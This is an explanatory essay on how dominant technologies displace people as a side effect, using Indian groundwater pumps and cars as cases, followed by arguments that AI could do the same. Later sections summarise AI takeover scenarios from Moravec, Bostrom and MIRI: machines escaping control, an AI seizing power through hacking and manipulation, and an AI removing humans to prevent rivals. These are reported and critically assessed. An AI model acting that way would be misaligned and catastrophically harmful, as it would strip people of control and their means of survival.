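# How a dominant technology can harm people by displacing them without intending to, and whether AI could

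## What incidental displacement is and when it does serious harm

A technology can seriously harm people, even when it works as it should and nobody wishes them harm, by taking something they live on, such as water, land or paid work. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) think it could do this to most or all of humanity. Others, including many economists, expect trade and property to protect people. This kind of displacement is much older than AI, and irrigation in southern India is a good example.

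Farmers in the dry east of Karnataka water their crops from borewells, narrow shafts that go hundreds of feet down into rock. These wells multiplied from the 1990s, and heavy pumping and a long drought lowered the groundwater. *Way Down in the Hole* (Blakeslee, Fishman and Srinivasan, 2020) draws on a survey of 1,408 households in 102 villages there. Of the households that had ever drilled, about 62% had seen their first borewell fail. How long a well lasts depends largely on which cracks in the rock it happens to meet, so the study could compare neighbours who had had different luck. Households whose first well had failed earned about 25% less from farming, had about 24% less wealth in possessions other than land, and owed some 60% more debt.

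### Terms

The motor pump is a dominant technology in such places: people use it so widely that it sets the prices, spaces and rules for everyone, including those who do not use it. A farmer who lifts water from an old open well with bullocks owns no pump, but the depth of his water depends on other people's pumps. If his well dries up because of them, he has suffered incidental displacement, which is any loss of a population's resources, activities or roles as a side effect of something others do for another purpose.

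Thousands of pumps irrigating crops can lower the water table even when every pump works properly and no one intends harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, found that AI policy analysts had sorted dangers into misuse and accidents, which leaves out harms like this. They proposed adding a "structural" perspective, which looks at how a technology changes the situation in which people act. Their example is the European railways before the First World War. On one reading, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation, although the trains ran as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that in many such situations, changing one person's behaviour would barely change the risk.

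Structural risk is a broader idea than incidental displacement because it also includes events such as nuclear crises that displace nobody. Its boundaries are also unclear. Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss a fatal 2018 crash of a self-driving Uber car, which looked like a purely technical failure until investigators learned that engineers under commercial pressure had switched off the emergency brake. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* cautions that a category of risks in which structural causes are "especially important" would have vague boundaries.

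People can foresee a harm without intending it. *When the well runs dry* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that the Karnataka farmers had known for years that their water was running out. Another Indian farmer could have afforded water-saving drip irrigation, but he told the news site Dialogue Earth that he saw no point in it because his neighbours would go on flooding their fields and the water table would keep falling whatever he did.

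Philosophers have long argued over how much this difference matters morally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* contrasts a bomber who kills civilians to break the enemy's will with one who aims at a military target and foresees that civilians will die. The doctrine holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of doing good when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same end. The good must also be in proportion to the harm, and plausible versions require people to keep the harm as small as they can. Lack of intent is therefore not enough to excuse a harm, and calling a displacement incidental leaves open whether anyone is to blame for it.

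### Three kinds of displacement

- Resource displacement: the technology uses up, bids up or degrades something people need, as when deep pumps drain the water from under a shallow well.
- Niche displacement: surroundings change to suit the technology until an older activity no longer works, though nobody forbids it. A town that has rearranged itself around the car is hard to live in on foot.
- Role displacement: the technology does what others used to need people for, so that those people lose income, bargaining power or influence. Power looms did this to handloom weavers.

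One technology can do several of these at once. Janakarajan and Moench (2002), in *Are wells a potential threat to farmers' wellbeing?*, studied Tamil Nadu, the state next to Karnataka. Villages there had for centuries irrigated from shared reservoirs known as tanks. Private wells undermined the upkeep of the tanks, and control over water passed from communities to individuals. Although no law had banned tanks, their share of India's irrigated area fell from about 19% in the 1950s to about 6% in 1996–97.

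The kinds also interact. Someone who loses a resource but keeps a wage can often buy it back or buy a substitute, while someone who has also lost the wage has no money to do either. Much of the worry about AI is about people losing both.

### From a spreading technology to a lost living

The chain starts when people adopt a technology because it pays them to. In Gujarat, India, the number of electrified pump sets and tube wells rose from 5,401 in 1960–61 to 317,403 in 1985–86, according to an extract on Scroll.in from Bela Bhatia's book *India's Forgotten Country*. Subsidised electricity and cheap credit encouraged adoption, and so did higher yields. Janakarajan and Moench cite yields a third to a half higher on land watered from wells than from surface sources.

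Next, the technology takes up or alters something. *Sustaining Groundwater* (Sekhri 2013) uses monitoring-well readings to show that the water table fell by more than 16 metres in parts of Gujarat and Rajasthan between 1980 and 2010.

An older activity can stop being viable at a quite sharp threshold. A surface pump relies on air pressure to push water up, which in practice works only to a depth of about 8 metres. Below that, a farmer must buy a submersible pump, which costs much more, or stop pumping. Sekhri later used this limit in *Wells, Water, and Welfare* (2014) to estimate the effect on villages. Poverty was 9 to 10% higher where the water lay below the cutoff, and disputes over irrigation water rose by 25% around the cutoff.

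People then adapt or suffer, and often do both. In Karnataka, members of households with failed wells took jobs off the farm. These jobs brought in about 12,000 rupees a year, nearly replacing the roughly 14,000 lost on the farm, so total income barely changed. But in adjusting, these households cut spending on food by about a tenth, and school enrolment among their children aged 12 to 18 dropped by 11 percentage points.

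Adaptation can also cause further displacement. When farmers who can afford it deepen their wells, the water drops further for everyone else, which Janakarajan and Moench call competitive deepening. In Tamil Nadu the number of wells kept rising after the early 1980s while the area they irrigated stayed flat, so farmers were paying for more wells to reach much the same water.

### Four conditions for serious harm

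The severity of the harm depends on four conditions: people rely on what the technology displaces, the technology competes with them for it, they have no good substitute and receive no adequate compensation, and they lack the power to stop the process. Removing any one reduces the harm, and groundwater offers an example for each.

Dependence varies even within one household over a single year. In the rainy season, when rain replaced most of the water a well would have supplied, Karnataka families with a failed well cultivated about as much land as their neighbours, although they grew less of the valuable fruit and vegetables that need steady watering. In the dry season, the share of households growing anything at all fell from about 60% to about 30%.

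Competition depends on how scarce the resource is. Sekhri reports that in 15% of India's administrative blocks, people were drawing more groundwater each year than nature replaced. Where rain replaces the water that pumps remove, a farmer can run a pump for decades with little harm to the neighbours, so the pump is almost entirely beneficial.

The clearest evidence concerns substitutes. Blakeslee and colleagues split the villages they studied by the number of people working for larger firms within five kilometres. Where such jobs were scarce, a failed well cut a household's total income by about 21,000 rupees a year, compared with an average income of about 81,000 for households with a working first well. Where jobs were plentiful, a failed well raised total income by about 22,000. Each estimate is imprecise on its own, but the difference between them is statistically significant. Compensation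 played almost no part, since extra income from the government was only about 500 rupees.

A substitute may also be far from home. *When water runs out* (Fishman, Jain and Kishore, 2026) compares 40 villages in Gujarat where the water table falls at different speeds because of geology. Blakeslee and colleagues, citing an earlier version of that research, report that farming methods changed little and migration rose markedly, especially among young men.

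People's power to stop the process depends partly on the law. In *Acton v Blundell*, an English case of 1843, a colliery sank two coal pits and a neighbour's well ran dry. The court held that a landowner may take the water under his own land and that the neighbour had no claim for the loss. Fong (1985), in *Damage to Neighbouring Building by Removal of Underground Water*, traces how English judges extended the rule until, by 1895, even a landowner who drew off the water out of malice was safe from a lawsuit. A court in Ontario later let homeowners sue when a public body's pumping had cracked their houses. That decision gave neighbours a new legal remedy, though for damage to buildings rather than wells.

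India largely inherited the English approach. Landowners may pump groundwater free of charge, and any limit is very hard to enforce because the country has more than 27 million private tube wells. Some places do have local control. An organiser in Rajasthan told IndiaSpend that councils along the river Arvari monitor withdrawals and keep the water table above a set level so that the poorest users can still use their shallow wells. This is an organiser's account, not a measured result, but it describes what removing the fourth condition would look like.

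Authority achieves little without an effective way to use it. Punjab and Haryana passed laws that made farmers transplant rice later in the year to save groundwater, but Sekhri found that groundwater use went up.

### Grades of outcome

Writers on AI do not all mean the same thing by "serious harm". This report uses four grades. The mildest is the loss of a livelihood, as in Karnataka. The second is the loss of influence, meaning people's say over what happens around them. In Tamil Nadu, farmers who bought water from better-supplied neighbours steadily lost bargaining power as water grew scarce. The third grade is the death of many people, and the fourth is human extinction.

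These grades of harm need not occur in order. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a "relative" disempowerment in which people stay rich or grow richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. In "absolute" disempowerment, they can no longer meet their basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. The paper argues that this could plausibly end in human extinction.

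Each more serious level of harm needs its own argument. To kill many people, displacement must take away their food, water or shelter faster than they can replace it. To end humanity, it must do so everywhere and leave no refuge. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) includes a relevant objection: powerful countries arguably control weaker ones today but do not wipe them out, and most colonised countries eventually became independent.

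### Alignment, and four views on AI

In AI research, alignment is the degree to which a system does what people want. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word to economies and states. The best-known fear about AI is that developers will build a misaligned system that pursues its own goals, which conflict with human welfare, and is capable enough to achieve them.

Incidental displacement does not require any of that. A pump can harm the family next door while doing exactly what its owner wants. An AI system that did what its owner wanted could also take over other people's work or bid up the price of their electricity. Kulveit and colleagues therefore conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be sufficient, though a misaligned system could displace people too.

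Four views of where this leads have shaped the debate. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected robots to outbid people for the matter and energy that human life requires. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argues that competition alone could push people out, through a "production web" of automated companies that trade with one another and no longer need human workers or customers. Kulveit and colleagues hold that economies, cultures and states serve people largely because they depend on people, and would drift away from human interests once AI did the work. Many economists expect people will still be provided for, because trade can benefit even the less productive side and people can own or tax the machines.

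## How one technology can crowd out other ways of living

In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), the social critic Ivan Illich described how a product can shut out older ways of meeting a need without anyone forbidding them. He called this radical monopoly, and his main example was the car.

An ordinary monopoly belongs to a firm. If Coca-Cola were the only soft drink on sale in Nicaragua, people there could still drink water or beer. The monopoly would become radical only if Coke were the only practical way to quench their thirst. A radical monopoly is the dominance of a type of product, and it mostly excludes things people used to do for themselves. Ten competing firms can fill a street with cars as easily as one, so breaking up a car maker would not help someone trying to cross the road.

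Illich's essay *Energy and Equity* (1973) describes two stages. Society first rearranges itself around the heaviest users of a product, and then everyone else has to buy at least a minimum amount of it. Laws often contribute to the second stage. Mexico set standards for new houses to protect buyers from bad builders, but people who built their own homes in their spare time could not meet them. In Massachusetts, Illich reported, the self-built share of one-family houses fell from 32% in 1945 to 11% in 1970, although the tools and materials had improved. He blamed building codes, unions and mortgage rules. Rising incomes may explain part of the fall, since more people could afford a builder.

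### How the car displaced walking

Before cars could go fast in cities, other people had to leave the roadway. In American cities around 1910, children played in the street and adults crossed where they liked. Norton (2007) traced how this changed in *Street Rivals*, using newspapers, trade journals and court rulings. Most judges upheld pedestrians' right to use the roadway, and most people thought restricting cars was the way to make streets safe. Traffic accidents probably killed well over 210,000 Americans in the 1920s. In cities, about three-quarters of the dead were pedestrians.

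In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a law requiring every car to carry a device that would shut off its engine at 25 miles per hour. Local motor interests paid for a large campaign against it, and voters rejected it by about seven to one. The scare led the car's promoters to organise. They spread the word "jaywalker", from "jay", meaning a country bumpkin, for people who crossed the street away from the corner. Boy Scouts handed out cards explaining the offence, and at a parade in New York a clown let a slow Model T bump him repeatedly. By 1930 most people accepted, some grudgingly, that streets were mainly for motor vehicles.

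Given this history, the car is only partly an example of incidental displacement. Norton, in *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*, attributes the change to a deliberate effort to alter laws, customs and engineering standards, not to a side effect of technological progress or to a free market. The campaigners intended to move pedestrians out of the roadway, but they did not intend to harm the village shops and neighbourhood friendships that suffered later, so "incidental" fits those losses better.

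Once people could travel fast, destinations spread out. Illich wrote that vehicles above a certain speed create distances that only vehicles can shrink. Where ambulances operate, health services can put a clinic farther away than a parent can carry a sick child. He also wrote that Andean mountain villages lose some of their own market trade once trucks can reach them.

Traffic also makes walking slower and more dangerous. For *Driven To Excess*, Hart and Parkhurst (2011) interviewed people on a busy road in Bristol, England, who often waited as long as five minutes for a gap in the traffic. People without cars lose access to places they used to reach. Hart and Parkhurst observe that driving tends to turn from a benefit into a necessity as shops and services centralise. More households then have a reason to buy a car, which adds to the traffic and takes customers from the shops within walking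 distance.

### Illich's calculation of how fast a car really goes

Illich argued that drivers lose time as well. His "model American male" devoted more than 1,600 hours a year to his car. That included time spent driving, sitting in traffic, parking and looking for the car, as well as working to pay for the purchase, petrol, tolls, insurance, taxes and fines. He travelled 7,500 miles in it, which works out to 4.7 miles per hour, slightly faster than walking.

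The division is correct, but the 1,600 hours are doubtful. Illich did not say how they were split between travel and earning the money to pay for the car, and he admitted that little research was available. Suppose the man averages 25 miles per hour while moving and loses 200 hours a year to parking and delays. He then spends 500 hours in or around the car, which leaves 1,100 hours of work to pay for it. That is 55% of a 2,000-hour working year, an implausibly large share of anyone's pay. Elsewhere Illich put transport at 23% of American spending. If the driver spends 23% of his working hours earning money for the car, the total drops to 960 hours and his effective speed rises to about 8 miles per hour, roughly twice walking pace.

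The result also depends on wages. A well-paid driver earns the cost of a car in fewer hours than a cleaner does, so the same car is effectively faster for the richer person. Miles are also a poor measure of benefit because they leave out the passengers and shopping a car carries, and its value to someone who cannot walk far. But if shops moved away because people had cars, some of the 7,500 miles only make up for the loss of a shop nearby.

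### Traffic and friendships between neighbours

The social effects are easier to observe than the hours. In *The Environmental Quality of City Streets* (1972), Appleyard and Lintell compared three neighbouring San Francisco streets with similar buildings and different amounts of traffic. They interviewed twelve residents on each street for about an hour, without telling them the study was about traffic, and asked them to point out on a photograph where their friends and acquaintances lived. Hart and Parkhurst repeated the exercise in Bristol in 2008 with 20 households on each of three streets.

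| Street | Vehicles per day | Friends per person | Acquaintances per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, light traffic | 2,000 | 3.0 | 6.3 |
| San Francisco, moderate | 8,700 | 1.3 | 4.1 |
| San Francisco, heavy | 15,750 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Bristol, light traffic | 140 | 5.35 | 6.1 |
| Bristol, moderate | 8,420 | 2.45 | 3.65 |
| Bristol, heavy | 21,130 | 1.15 | 2.8 |

The pattern is the same in both cities, but the streets differed in more than traffic. Residents of the quiet San Francisco street had lived there for 16 years on average, and half of them rented. On the busy street, the average was 8 years and 92% rented. Long-standing homeowners with children would probably know more neighbours anywhere. Appleyard and Lintell did not claim statistical significance, and they found that middle-aged residents had similar numbers of friends on all three streets. The difference was among the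 young and the old, who depend more on the people nearby.

Hart and Parkhurst reported statistically significant differences, but their test overstates the certainty of those results. It treated every friendship as a separate observation, even though the friendships came from only 60 households. Their quiet street was also a dead end, which may itself help neighbours to meet.

Part of the difference in San Francisco may come from who moved away. About ten years earlier, the city had connected the two busier streets to a freeway, and traffic on them grew. Families with children left the busiest street, and single people and couples who cared more about access tended to replace them. This weakens the claim that traffic ends friendships between people who stay, but it also shows that people were literally displaced. Some older residents found moving too costly and remained on a street that suited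 them badly.

Interviews in Bristol suggest how traffic could directly affect people. A man on the busy road compared the traffic to a mountain range that cut him off from the other side. A mother on the moderately busy street discouraged her children from making friends across the road, so they would not have to cross it often.

### Children who no longer go out alone

Children cannot drive, so they lose the most when a place becomes hard to use on foot. *Children's independent mobility* (Shaw, Watson and colleagues, 2013) compared surveys of English pupils and their parents from 1971, 1990 and 2010. According to Travelwest's *Declining Independent Mobility among children*, 86% of parents of primary-school children said in 1971 that they let their children travel home from school alone. That share fell to 35% in 1990 and 25% in 2010. Adults accompanied children on 62% of their other journeys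 in 2010, up from 41% in 1971.

Traffic is probably one of several causes. Parents may also worry about strangers, or find it convenient to drop a child off on the way to work. In Bristol, every parent interviewed on the two busier streets accompanied their children to school, mostly by car, while on the quiet street only eight of the twenty did. Hart and Parkhurst thought the children faced similar hazards on the way to school, so traffic outside the front door may have influenced parents more than hazards along the route. Parents who respond by driving also add to the traffic that other children face.

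Other countries with many cars have kept more of this freedom. In Germany, 76% of primary pupils travelled home alone, according to 2010 figures reported in The Independent's *Only 25 per cent of children walk to school alone*. Most Finnish eight-year-olds are allowed to cross main roads and go home from school by themselves, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Worried parents are restricting children's freedom*. The car alone therefore does not determine how much freedom children have, and planning, custom and law must account for some of the difference.

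Allowing children more independence again may not be enough to restore what they lost. The University of Exeter's *Kids face a cliff edge in independence which can impact mental health* (2026) describes a study of almost 9,000 young people in England, which found that more independence was not automatically linked to better wellbeing. Among adolescents who felt unsafe travelling in their neighbourhood, it was linked to worse wellbeing.

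### What people gained

People bought cars for good reasons, some of which appear in Illich's own examples. In the 1930s Mexico built dirt roads that slow, heavy trucks used occasionally. Villagers could ride to market with their pigs, and anyone could reach any part of the country in a few days. Illich approved of this but objected to the highways that followed, on which peasants had to take a bus without the pig or sell it to a trucker. He objected to the speed, and he set the harmful threshold at about 15 miles per hour, though he acknowledged that his information was limited.

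Illich also conceded that roads bring more money into an economy, but he could be sentimental about what they replaced. Thailand filled in major canals to build roads, and families could no longer use the boats that had carried them and their rice. Illich wrote that villages cut off in the dry season had used the time for meditation and festivities, but being cut off would also have made it harder for a villager to reach a surgeon. Hart and Parkhurst, who are critical of cars, agree that owning one has generally made it easier for people who can drive to get where they want to go.

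Historians disagree about how much the public chose this. Norton cites Scott Bottles, who concluded from the history of Los Angeles that people preferred cars to mass transport and that the city followed their preference. Clay McShane gave more weight to planners and motoring groups who wanted to rebuild cities. Both can be partly right, because people's preferences and a city's layout influence each other.

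### What each buyer agreed to

An invented town of 1,000 households shows how voluntary purchases can add up to a loss. Each household gives its shopping trip a score. Walking to the local shop scores 10. Driving to a supermarket scores 12 on empty roads, but the score falls steadily as more households drive, reaching 8 when they all do. If fewer than 600 households use the local shop, it closes and walking then scores 2.

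The first household to buy a car gains almost 2 points. When the 401st buys one, driving still scores about 10.4, so that household gains as well. But the shop then closes, and the other 599 households fall from 10 to 2, which gives them a strong reason to buy cars too. If they all do, every household ends at 8, 2 points lower than at the start, although each one gained when it bought its car. A household that cannot afford a car stays at 2.

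If driving instead still scored 11 on full roads, every household with a car would be better off, and only those without one would be worse off. Car purchases would look the same in both towns, so sales figures cannot show whether people are better off overall. They also don't cover people who never had the choice.

Car buyers in this town consent to owning a car but not to the closing of the shop, and no single buyer could have kept it open by refusing to buy one. Illich noticed that many more people are against cars than against driving them, since each driver thinks the harm from one more car is insignificant. Hart and Parkhurst add that the people who suffer from traffic often create it on someone else's street. A household can refuse a car and put up with the inconvenience, but a firm that refuses a cheaper technology may go out of business.

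Illich concluded that people need protection from radical monopoly even when most of them want the product. Someone who values speed could fairly object that this puts Illich's judgement above their own. He answered that communities should set limits through politics. Cincinnati's voters rejected such a limit in 1923, after a one-sided campaign and long before anyone could see what cities built for cars would be like.

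Later decisions can bring back an option that a technology has crowded out. From 1962 Copenhagen removed 2 to 3% of the parking in its centre each year while it improved public spaces, cycling and public transport. People hardly noticed each cut, so the policy avoided a political backlash. Gradual change had favoured cars in San Francisco, where traffic built up over a decade or more and residents could see no particular agency to blame. Those on the busiest street petitioned for a sign to keep out trucks and buses. The sign that went up was small, matched its background and did not mention buses, and truck drivers learned that they could ignore it.

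## The view that machines will take the land and energy people need

People who lost the street or the corner shop to cars could still buy food. In his book *Robot* (1999), Hans Moravec, who built robots at Carnegie Mellon University, described a displacement that would leave people unable to buy even food.

Most people who know Moravec's passage know it from *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), which quoted it at length in the magazine Wired. Bill Joy was then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Moravec wrote that when the Panama land bridge joined the Americas, placental mammals from the north wiped out almost all of the south's marsupials within a few thousand years, because they had slightly better metabolisms, reproduction and nervous systems. He expected superior robots to do the same to people in a completely free market. Robotic industries would compete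 with each other for matter, energy and space, "incidentally driving their price beyond human reach", until people could no longer afford the necessities of life.

### How robots could outbid people

Suppose a hectare of farmland feeds ten people and rents for $500 a year, which adds $50 to each person's yearly food bill. A robot company could earn $20,000 a year by covering the hectare with solar panels. To keep the land, the farmer has to match that amount in rent, which raises each person's share to $2,000. Somebody living on $1,500 a year can no longer afford to eat. If the company wants only a few hectares, people can buy food grown elsewhere, so the danger depends on robot companies wanting a very large share of all land.

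Moravec did not think the market would be completely free. He wrote that governments could use taxes to support people "in high style" on what robots produced, perhaps for a long while. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) had already described how. A company can replace its workers, but its owners remain until they sell, so one option was to give every citizen shares in trusts that own automated industries. Another was to tax robot companies and pay the money out as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age "towards birth". Robots would have no vote, and people would write the law into the software that runs each company, so that the company would not want to cheat.

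He saw weaknesses in this plan. A community that taxed too heavily would drive the companies away and lose the revenue. Companies competing for customers would also build detailed models of human psychology and steer people with subtle cues, as adults steer toddlers.

Moravec did not expect the arrangement to last. *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec* distinguishes "tame" machines, which would look after people for a time, from "wild" ones outside human control, to which it says the future belongs. In a 1995 interview in Elon University's prediction database, he described how machines might become wild. A company goes bankrupt and leaves its research robots unsupervised in space, where they compete, evolve and turn all the local material into more machines. This did not trouble him much, because he thought of such machines as humanity's children and believed parents should eventually bow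 out. Joy worried about it a good deal, and mainly about self-replication, since a bomb explodes once but a robot that can copy itself may become many.

### Anthills and building sites

The best-known version of the argument does not involve a market. *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (de Haldevang, 2018) reproduces it from Hawking's last book. Hawking wrote that a person in charge of a hydroelectric project has nothing against ants, but if there is an anthill in the area to be flooded, "too bad for the ants". No one outbids the ants for the land, because the engineer never treats them as a party to the decision. Hawking thought the danger from AI came from its competence at pursuing goals that differ from ours and required no malice.

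In a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014), reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an AI that uses tiny automated factories to cover the Earth's surface with solar panels, nuclear reactors, supercomputers and rocket launchers, perhaps within days or weeks. People die because their habitat is gone. By this point in the story, the AI has deliberately taken control, and only the deaths from construction are incidental. *Superintelligence 8*, an outline of that part of the book, lists abilities the AI might use for the takeover, including hacking, social manipulation and earning money.

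Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the argument again in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if powerful AIs care nothing for people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". According to a review in The Listener, the book suggests, for example, that the AI might boil away the oceans by using them as coolant, or surround the sun with solar collectors and leave the Earth in the dark.

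Both men work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *The Problem* gives three reasons why such an AI would kill people. It would use resources that people need, it would remove people because they might build a rival AI, and its growing machinery would ruin the environment. Killing people to prevent a rival is intentional. The use of resources can kill people as a side effect, as when an AI takes the sunlight, but MIRI also mentions using the matter in human bodies, and that killing would be a means to an end. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not act soon, and that figure covers all three reasons.

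A program could have a use for land because computers need electricity, cooling and materials, whatever the programs on them are for. *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, a page on the book's website, compares this to mining. Humans evolved no desire for what lies a hundred metres underground, yet they dig enormous pits because they want things made of metal.

MIRI's claim that waste heat and other by-products could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months depends on how fast machinery can multiply. People now use roughly 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Ten doublings would raise human power use to about 20,000 terawatts. If nuclear reactors supplied that energy, it would heat the planet about as much as making the sun one-sixth brighter would, far more than agriculture could survive. Ten doublings in three months means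 one every nine days, whereas the last doubling of human energy use took around four decades. MIRI is assuming machines that copy themselves, as bacteria do, and nobody has built an industry like that. At 3% growth a year, the same ten doublings would take about 230 years.

### The argument step by step

Stripped of its examples, the argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Machines become able to do nearly all work without human help, including mining, generating power and building more machines.
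2. Machines and people need some of the same things, such as land, energy, water and a tolerable climate.
3. Machine activity grows until it takes up or spoils most of at least one of these.
4. People cannot keep enough for themselves.
5. Nobody who could spare them does so.
6. Therefore people die out.

Moravec and the later writers agree on the first two premises but differ on why the growth continues (premise 3). Moravec describes a market in which a company that stops expanding loses to one that doesn't, and every machine may be doing exactly what its owner asked. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares instead describe an AI with a goal of its own that more resources would always help it achieve.

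They also disagree about how people lose their share (premise 4). In Moravec's version, people run out of money while the law stays in force. The others imagine an AI that takes land without paying for it. That AI would need its own goals and enough power to defeat armed states. For people not to be spared (premise 5), governments in a market would have to fail to tax the machines, or fail to spend the revenue on people. An AI with its own goals would have to care so little about people that it would not make even a small sacrifice to keep them alive.

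Markets are therefore enough to start displacing people, but taking land and energy from people without regard for their property would require AI with goals of its own. The market argument is incomplete because rising prices enrich whoever owns the land and energy, and those owners may be human. The argument based on AI goals avoids this problem, but it depends on developers building an AI that is both badly misaligned and overwhelmingly powerful.

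### What happened to South America's mammals

Moravec presented the marsupials as a case of better competitors winning quickly. Palaeontologists no longer tell the story that way.

The animals he had in mind include the sparassodonts, extinct marsupial relatives that were South America's leading mammalian predators. In *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators (Metatheria, Sparassodonta)*, Tarquini, Ladevèze and Prevosti (2022) used the fossil record to estimate how fast sparassodont species appeared and died out. They found that species began dying out faster than new ones appeared about 17 million years ago, and the group never recovered. By the time the land bridge formed, less than 3 million years ago, the last sparassodonts were disappearing or already gone.

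Tarquini and colleagues also found no significant link between the number of competing predator species and the decline of the sparassodonts. The decline correlated with a loss of prey species and with changes in temperature, sea level, carbon dioxide and the height of the Andes. This does not fully rule out a role for carnivores from the north, because some placental carnivores reached South America before the land bridge, from about nine million years ago, and in one of the study's datasets the sparassodonts' decline steepened at about that time.

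The sabre-toothed predators seem the most likely to have competed directly, since they lived on both continents. *No evidence for niche competition* (Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile, 2024) compared the climates in which their fossils occur. One northern species lived in different conditions from the southern sabre-tooth. The other could have tolerated similar conditions, but nobody has found it in Argentina, the only country where the southern species is known to have lived. The southern species therefore probably never met either northern one, though the main comparison used just 28 fossils and new finds could change this conclusion.

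Much the same may be true of other southern animals. According to an article in The Conversation, the native hoofed mammals were also largely gone, and the northern carnivores spread into territory that its previous occupants had already vacated. Juan Carrillo, who led a 2020 study of the whole exchange, found that extinctions in the south explain why northern mammals came to predominate there. He told Azar (2020) that the story of less competitive southerners was "oversimplified". According to TheScienceBreaker's *The puzzling history of South American mammals*, it is still unclear why the southern mammals died out.

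So the marsupial example does not support Moravec's rule that species "almost never survive encounters with superior competitors". His economic argument could still be right, because it is based on prices and the marsupials only illustrate it.

### What drives species extinct

Recent extinctions are a better test because biologists have often been able to observe the causes. Bellard, Marino and Courchamp (2022), in *Ranking threats to biodiversity and why it doesn't matter*, count more than 900 documented extinctions since 1500. Scientists usually blame five main threats: habitat destruction, overexploitation such as hunting, invasive species, climate change and pollution. *What is the evidence on indirect drivers of biodiversity loss worldwide?* reports that about a million more species are now at risk and that people have significantly altered about 75% of the land, mainly for farms, cities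 and infrastructure.

Introduced species come closest to Moravec's picture of a superior newcomer. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* reports that they contributed to 261 of 782 animal extinctions (about a third) and 39 of 153 plant extinctions (about a quarter). But introduced predators have been far deadlier than introduced competitors. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* finds that invasive species have wiped out native birds chiefly by eating them, their eggs or their chicks, and that rats and cats have done the most damage.

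Invasive species threaten 415 of the world's threatened amphibians, according to *Ongoing declines for the world's amphibians in the face of emerging threats*. But no amphibian in that study had moved into a worse extinction-risk category because of invasive species, except for those probably affected by a single fungal disease.

Competition may take a long time to cause extinctions. *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions* describes a mathematical model in which an introduced species leaves its natural enemies behind, keeps arriving from outside, and can eventually drive similar native species out of an area. The native species decline gradually first, so some losses to competition may be still to come. In the model, these extinctions are most likely when the environment is also changing for other reasons.

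Causes often combine, which is one reason to be careful about ranking them. In Hawaii, foraging pigs disturbed the ground, and mosquitoes spread into the altered habitat and carried malaria to native birds. Bellard and colleagues think global rankings of threats are of little use to conservation and could mislead policymakers.

Overall, the evidence fits Hawking's anthill much better than Moravec's marsupials. A farmer who drains a marsh displaces the frogs because he wants a field, not because he outperforms them at anything frogs do. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, described the worry about AI in these terms in *Why risk analysts think AI now poses a serious threat*, an article on the technology site ITPro. He said that humans have reshaped the Earth in ways that drove many species extinct, and that an AI that reshaped it more than humans have could leave it very difficult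 or impossible for people to live on.

### How many species a lost habitat takes with it

Ecologists use the species-area relation, S = cA^z, to estimate how many species are lost when habitat shrinks. S is the number of species in an area A, c depends on the region and the kind of organism, and z, often 0.25, describes how quickly the number of species rises with area.

Suppose a forest loses 90% of its area. The number of species it can support falls from cA^0.25 to c(0.1A)^0.25. The ratio of the second number to the first is 0.1^0.25, or about 0.56, so the forest eventually loses about 44% of its species.

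| Habitat lost | Species eventually lost (z = 0.25) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16% |
| 90% | 44% |
| 99% | 68% |
| 99.9% | 82% |

These figures are rough because they depend on z. A 90% loss of habitat eliminates 29% of species if z is 0.15, and 55% if z is 0.35. The calculation also assumes that none of the species can live on the converted land. Ecologists dispute whether the formula can predict species loss at all, since it describes how the number of species rises as an area grows, and the number may not fall along the same curve as the area shrinks.

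These extinctions can take a long time. If the forest had 1,000 species, perhaps 950 would still be there the year after the felling, although the remaining land can support only about 560. Ecologists call the other 390 an extinction debt. Old trees live on after their seedlings have stopped surviving, and small populations last until a run of bad years or inbreeding wipes them out. People can prevent some of these extinctions by restoring habitat in time. Meanwhile, a count of surviving species understates the damage.

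The formula predicts how many species will survive, but not whether a particular one will. Humans live on every continent and eat almost anything, and such species tend to survive when habitat shrinks. But a species can survive while an enormous number of its members die. If the number of animals in the forest is proportional to its area, losing 90% of the forest kills about 90% of the animals, even though more than half of the species survive. Similarly, machines that took most of the world's farmland could kill billions of people without ending humanity. To cause extinction, they would have to take nearly all of it or ruin something that people everywhere need to survive, such as the climate.

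### Elephants, plants and horses

A more general form of the analogy is based on intelligence rather than land. Grace and Young call it the second species argument, and they list Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell among those who have discussed it favourably. The argument is that humans dominate other animals because they think and coordinate better, and that AI will dominate humans because it will in effect be a species that does both better than they do. Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, gave ITPro a version in which a handful of humans with modern technology could threaten the future of a primate species of eight billion.

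Among other animals, though, intelligence and dominance are not closely linked. Elephants are much cleverer than beetles but have not obviously dominated them. Humans may also owe their position less to individual brainpower than to culture, which lets each generation build on what earlier ones learned. The importance of culture is less reassuring than it seems, because one AI system can pass what it has learned to others by copying files.

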